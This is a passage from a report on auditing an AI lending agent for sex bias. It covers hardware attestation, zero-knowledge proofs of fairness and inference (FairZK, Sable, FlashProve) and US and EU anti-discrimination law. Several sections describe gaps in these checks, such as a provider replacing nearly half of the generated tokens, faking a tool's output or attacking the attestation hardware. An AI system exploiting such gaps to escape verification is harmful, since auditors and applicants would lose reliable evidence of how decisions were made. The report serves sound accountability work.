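A commitment does not show that a record was true when the lender wrote it. It also can't reveal decisions the lender never recorded, so the auditor should compare the number of records with the numbers of credit-bureau inquiries and decision letters.

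Attested hardware provides evidence about which program ran. The processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the version she tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the auditor must then trust the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from physical side effects such as timing. According to noze, NVIDIA's document on its H100 chip puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. That exclusion matters because the lender, whose honesty is in question, may keep the machine in its own building. Hosting it in an independent data center would reduce the risk.

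An auditor who has the weights, the full context and the sampling seed can also recompute the outputs. Song notes that customers of closed models never have all three. An auditor could get them under a confidentiality agreement with a lender that runs its own model.

### Cryptographic proofs and the sizes they reach

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lender could use one to prove that a particular model produced a decision without revealing the model's weights.

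Proofs about fairness itself have so far covered small models. *FairProof* (2024) gives each person a certificate of how fairly a neural network treats similar people, and proves that the same network serves everyone. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) covers gaps between groups for any classifier that produces a score. *FairZK* (2025) calculates fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, so it doesn't need to prove a separate run for every test case. The largest model it handled had 47 million parameters, and the proof took 343 seconds.

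Proofs of inference, which show that a model produced a given output from a given input, have reached much larger models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports proofs for models with 30 to 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

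| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of one proof | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 19 seconds on one processor core | About 21 seconds on one thread |
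| Cost compared with ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times | About 72 to 94 times |

The two overhead figures use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient.

A proof of inference is useful together with a blind run because it ties the word "refuse" to a particular context, which the auditor can check for the title. The proof alone does not establish that the model ignored an applicant's sex. The lender could also prove every run in its matched-pair test. In the illustrative audit, 1,800 pairs with two model calls per version require 7,200 calls. At Solberg's figures for 4,096-token requests, the proofs would cost about $460, take nearly eight days on one GPU and need about a terabyte of storage.

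Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, which can behave differently from the original. In one test, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The lender would therefore have to use the whole-number version for real decisions and test that version for bias. Solberg also warns that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models.

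According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only the most likely next token by default. That could be enough for a one-word decision, but the reader's answers would need separate proofs. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, formally verified protocol and running code all match.

Song's system avoids whole-number arithmetic by checking random samples of the provider's ordinary computation. At its default settings, the provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. This tolerance is reasonable for catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but far too loose for checking a lending decision, which may depend on one token.

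Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover only a single model inference, so a provider could still fabricate a tool's output. For a credit record, the bureau could prevent this by signing its replies.

### What the law asks

Some laws forbid organizations from using a protected attribute, while others concern unequal outcomes. The audit above mainly examines whether the agent used sex as a factor, so it would not answer a complaint that the agent approved a smaller share of women than of men.

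| Law | Forbids using the attribute | Covers unequal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US credit) | Yes | Not under the CFPB's 2026 rule, now in dispute |
| Fair Housing Act (US mortgages and some other home loans) | Yes | Yes, through lawsuits |
| Title VII and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (US jobs) | Yes | Yes, through lawsuits |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (hiring and promotion) | No, other laws do | Yes, through a required audit |
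| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | No, other laws do | Yes, through a duty to examine data for bias |

In US lending, the amended Regulation B still covers some proxies. The official commentary, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, applies to neutral criteria that act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people. A lender would find it harder to deny intent if it learned from an audit that its agent penalizes mothers and changed nothing.

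NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, reports that a suit in Washington, D.C., asks a federal court to strike down the rule. The October suit that Rouzer describes is in Massachusetts. CFPB acknowledges that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers indirect discrimination, so the courts could reject the agency's reading.

Other laws may still apply to Bennett's loan. According to NCLC, the Fair Housing Act covers loans for improving or maintaining a home, and it protects familial status as well as sex. If Bennett wanted the $18,000 for a new roof, she might be able to challenge a neutral rule that disadvantaged mothers. Some states' laws also cover indirect discrimination in personal loans.

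**US employment.** The Supreme Court has allowed claims of indirect discrimination under both job laws in the table. Workers can still sue, but federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such cases. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission joined them in August.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's AI screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. The case tests whether applicants can sue the company that supplies the software. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported in June that a federal judge had refused to dismiss claims against Workday. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the court on November 10 not to let the applicants sue as a class,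 and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim.

Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the group. To belong to the group, a person must show that the tools "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. A record of each decision could show whether the tools did any of these things to a particular applicant.

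New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them. The employer must publish selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the ratio of each group's rate to the highest group's rate. The law sets no passing score and doesn't require a test of whether the tool uses sex, which a tool could do even if it selected men and women at equal rates.

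The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Developers of these systems must check their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and build in automatic logging. A substantial modification can require a new assessment. Under the 2024 text, these duties start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, so a lender has to confirm which date applies.

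### Holding the attribute for testing

A lender that doesn't know its applicants' sex can still run blind replays and matched-pair tests, in which the tester writes both versions of the application. But measuring how much a redacted application still reveals about sex requires a sample of people whose sex is known, and comparing approval rates for men and women requires knowing the sex of real applicants.

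US credit law generally bars lenders from asking about sex, race or religion, but Regulation B lets them ask for a self-test that meets certain conditions. NCLC notes that the 2026 changes did not affect the rules on requesting information. The results of a self-test can be privileged, which means that applicants and agencies can't demand them. A lender loses that protection if it uses the results to defend itself, so it should take legal advice before designing a test whose results it plans to publish.

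The 2024 text of the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, such as race, religion and health, when they can't detect or correct bias adequately with other data. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age don't count as especially sensitive data, so ordinary data-protection rules apply to them.

The lender can keep the attribute away from the agent by giving it to someone else:

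1. Each applicant answers an optional question about sex on a page that the auditor runs. The auditor stores the answer under the case number.
2. The lender sends the auditor the case numbers, redacted contexts and decisions.
3. The auditor matches the two sets of data and runs the tests.
4. She returns totals only, and leaves out groups small enough to identify someone.

The agent has no connection to the auditor's data, so an applicant's answer can't affect the decision on their application. The lender may change the agent because of the totals, as it did after the June test, but the totals give the new version no information about the next applicant. The auditor should also report how many applicants skipped the question and compare their approval rate with the rate for those who answered.

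This arrangement may need changes in the EU, because the AI Act's special permission to use sensitive data applies only if "other parties" cannot access it. It is debatable whether "other parties" includes an outside auditor working for the developer. A cautious developer could keep the data on race and religion in a locked system separate from the agent, and let the auditor run her tests there and take away only the totals.
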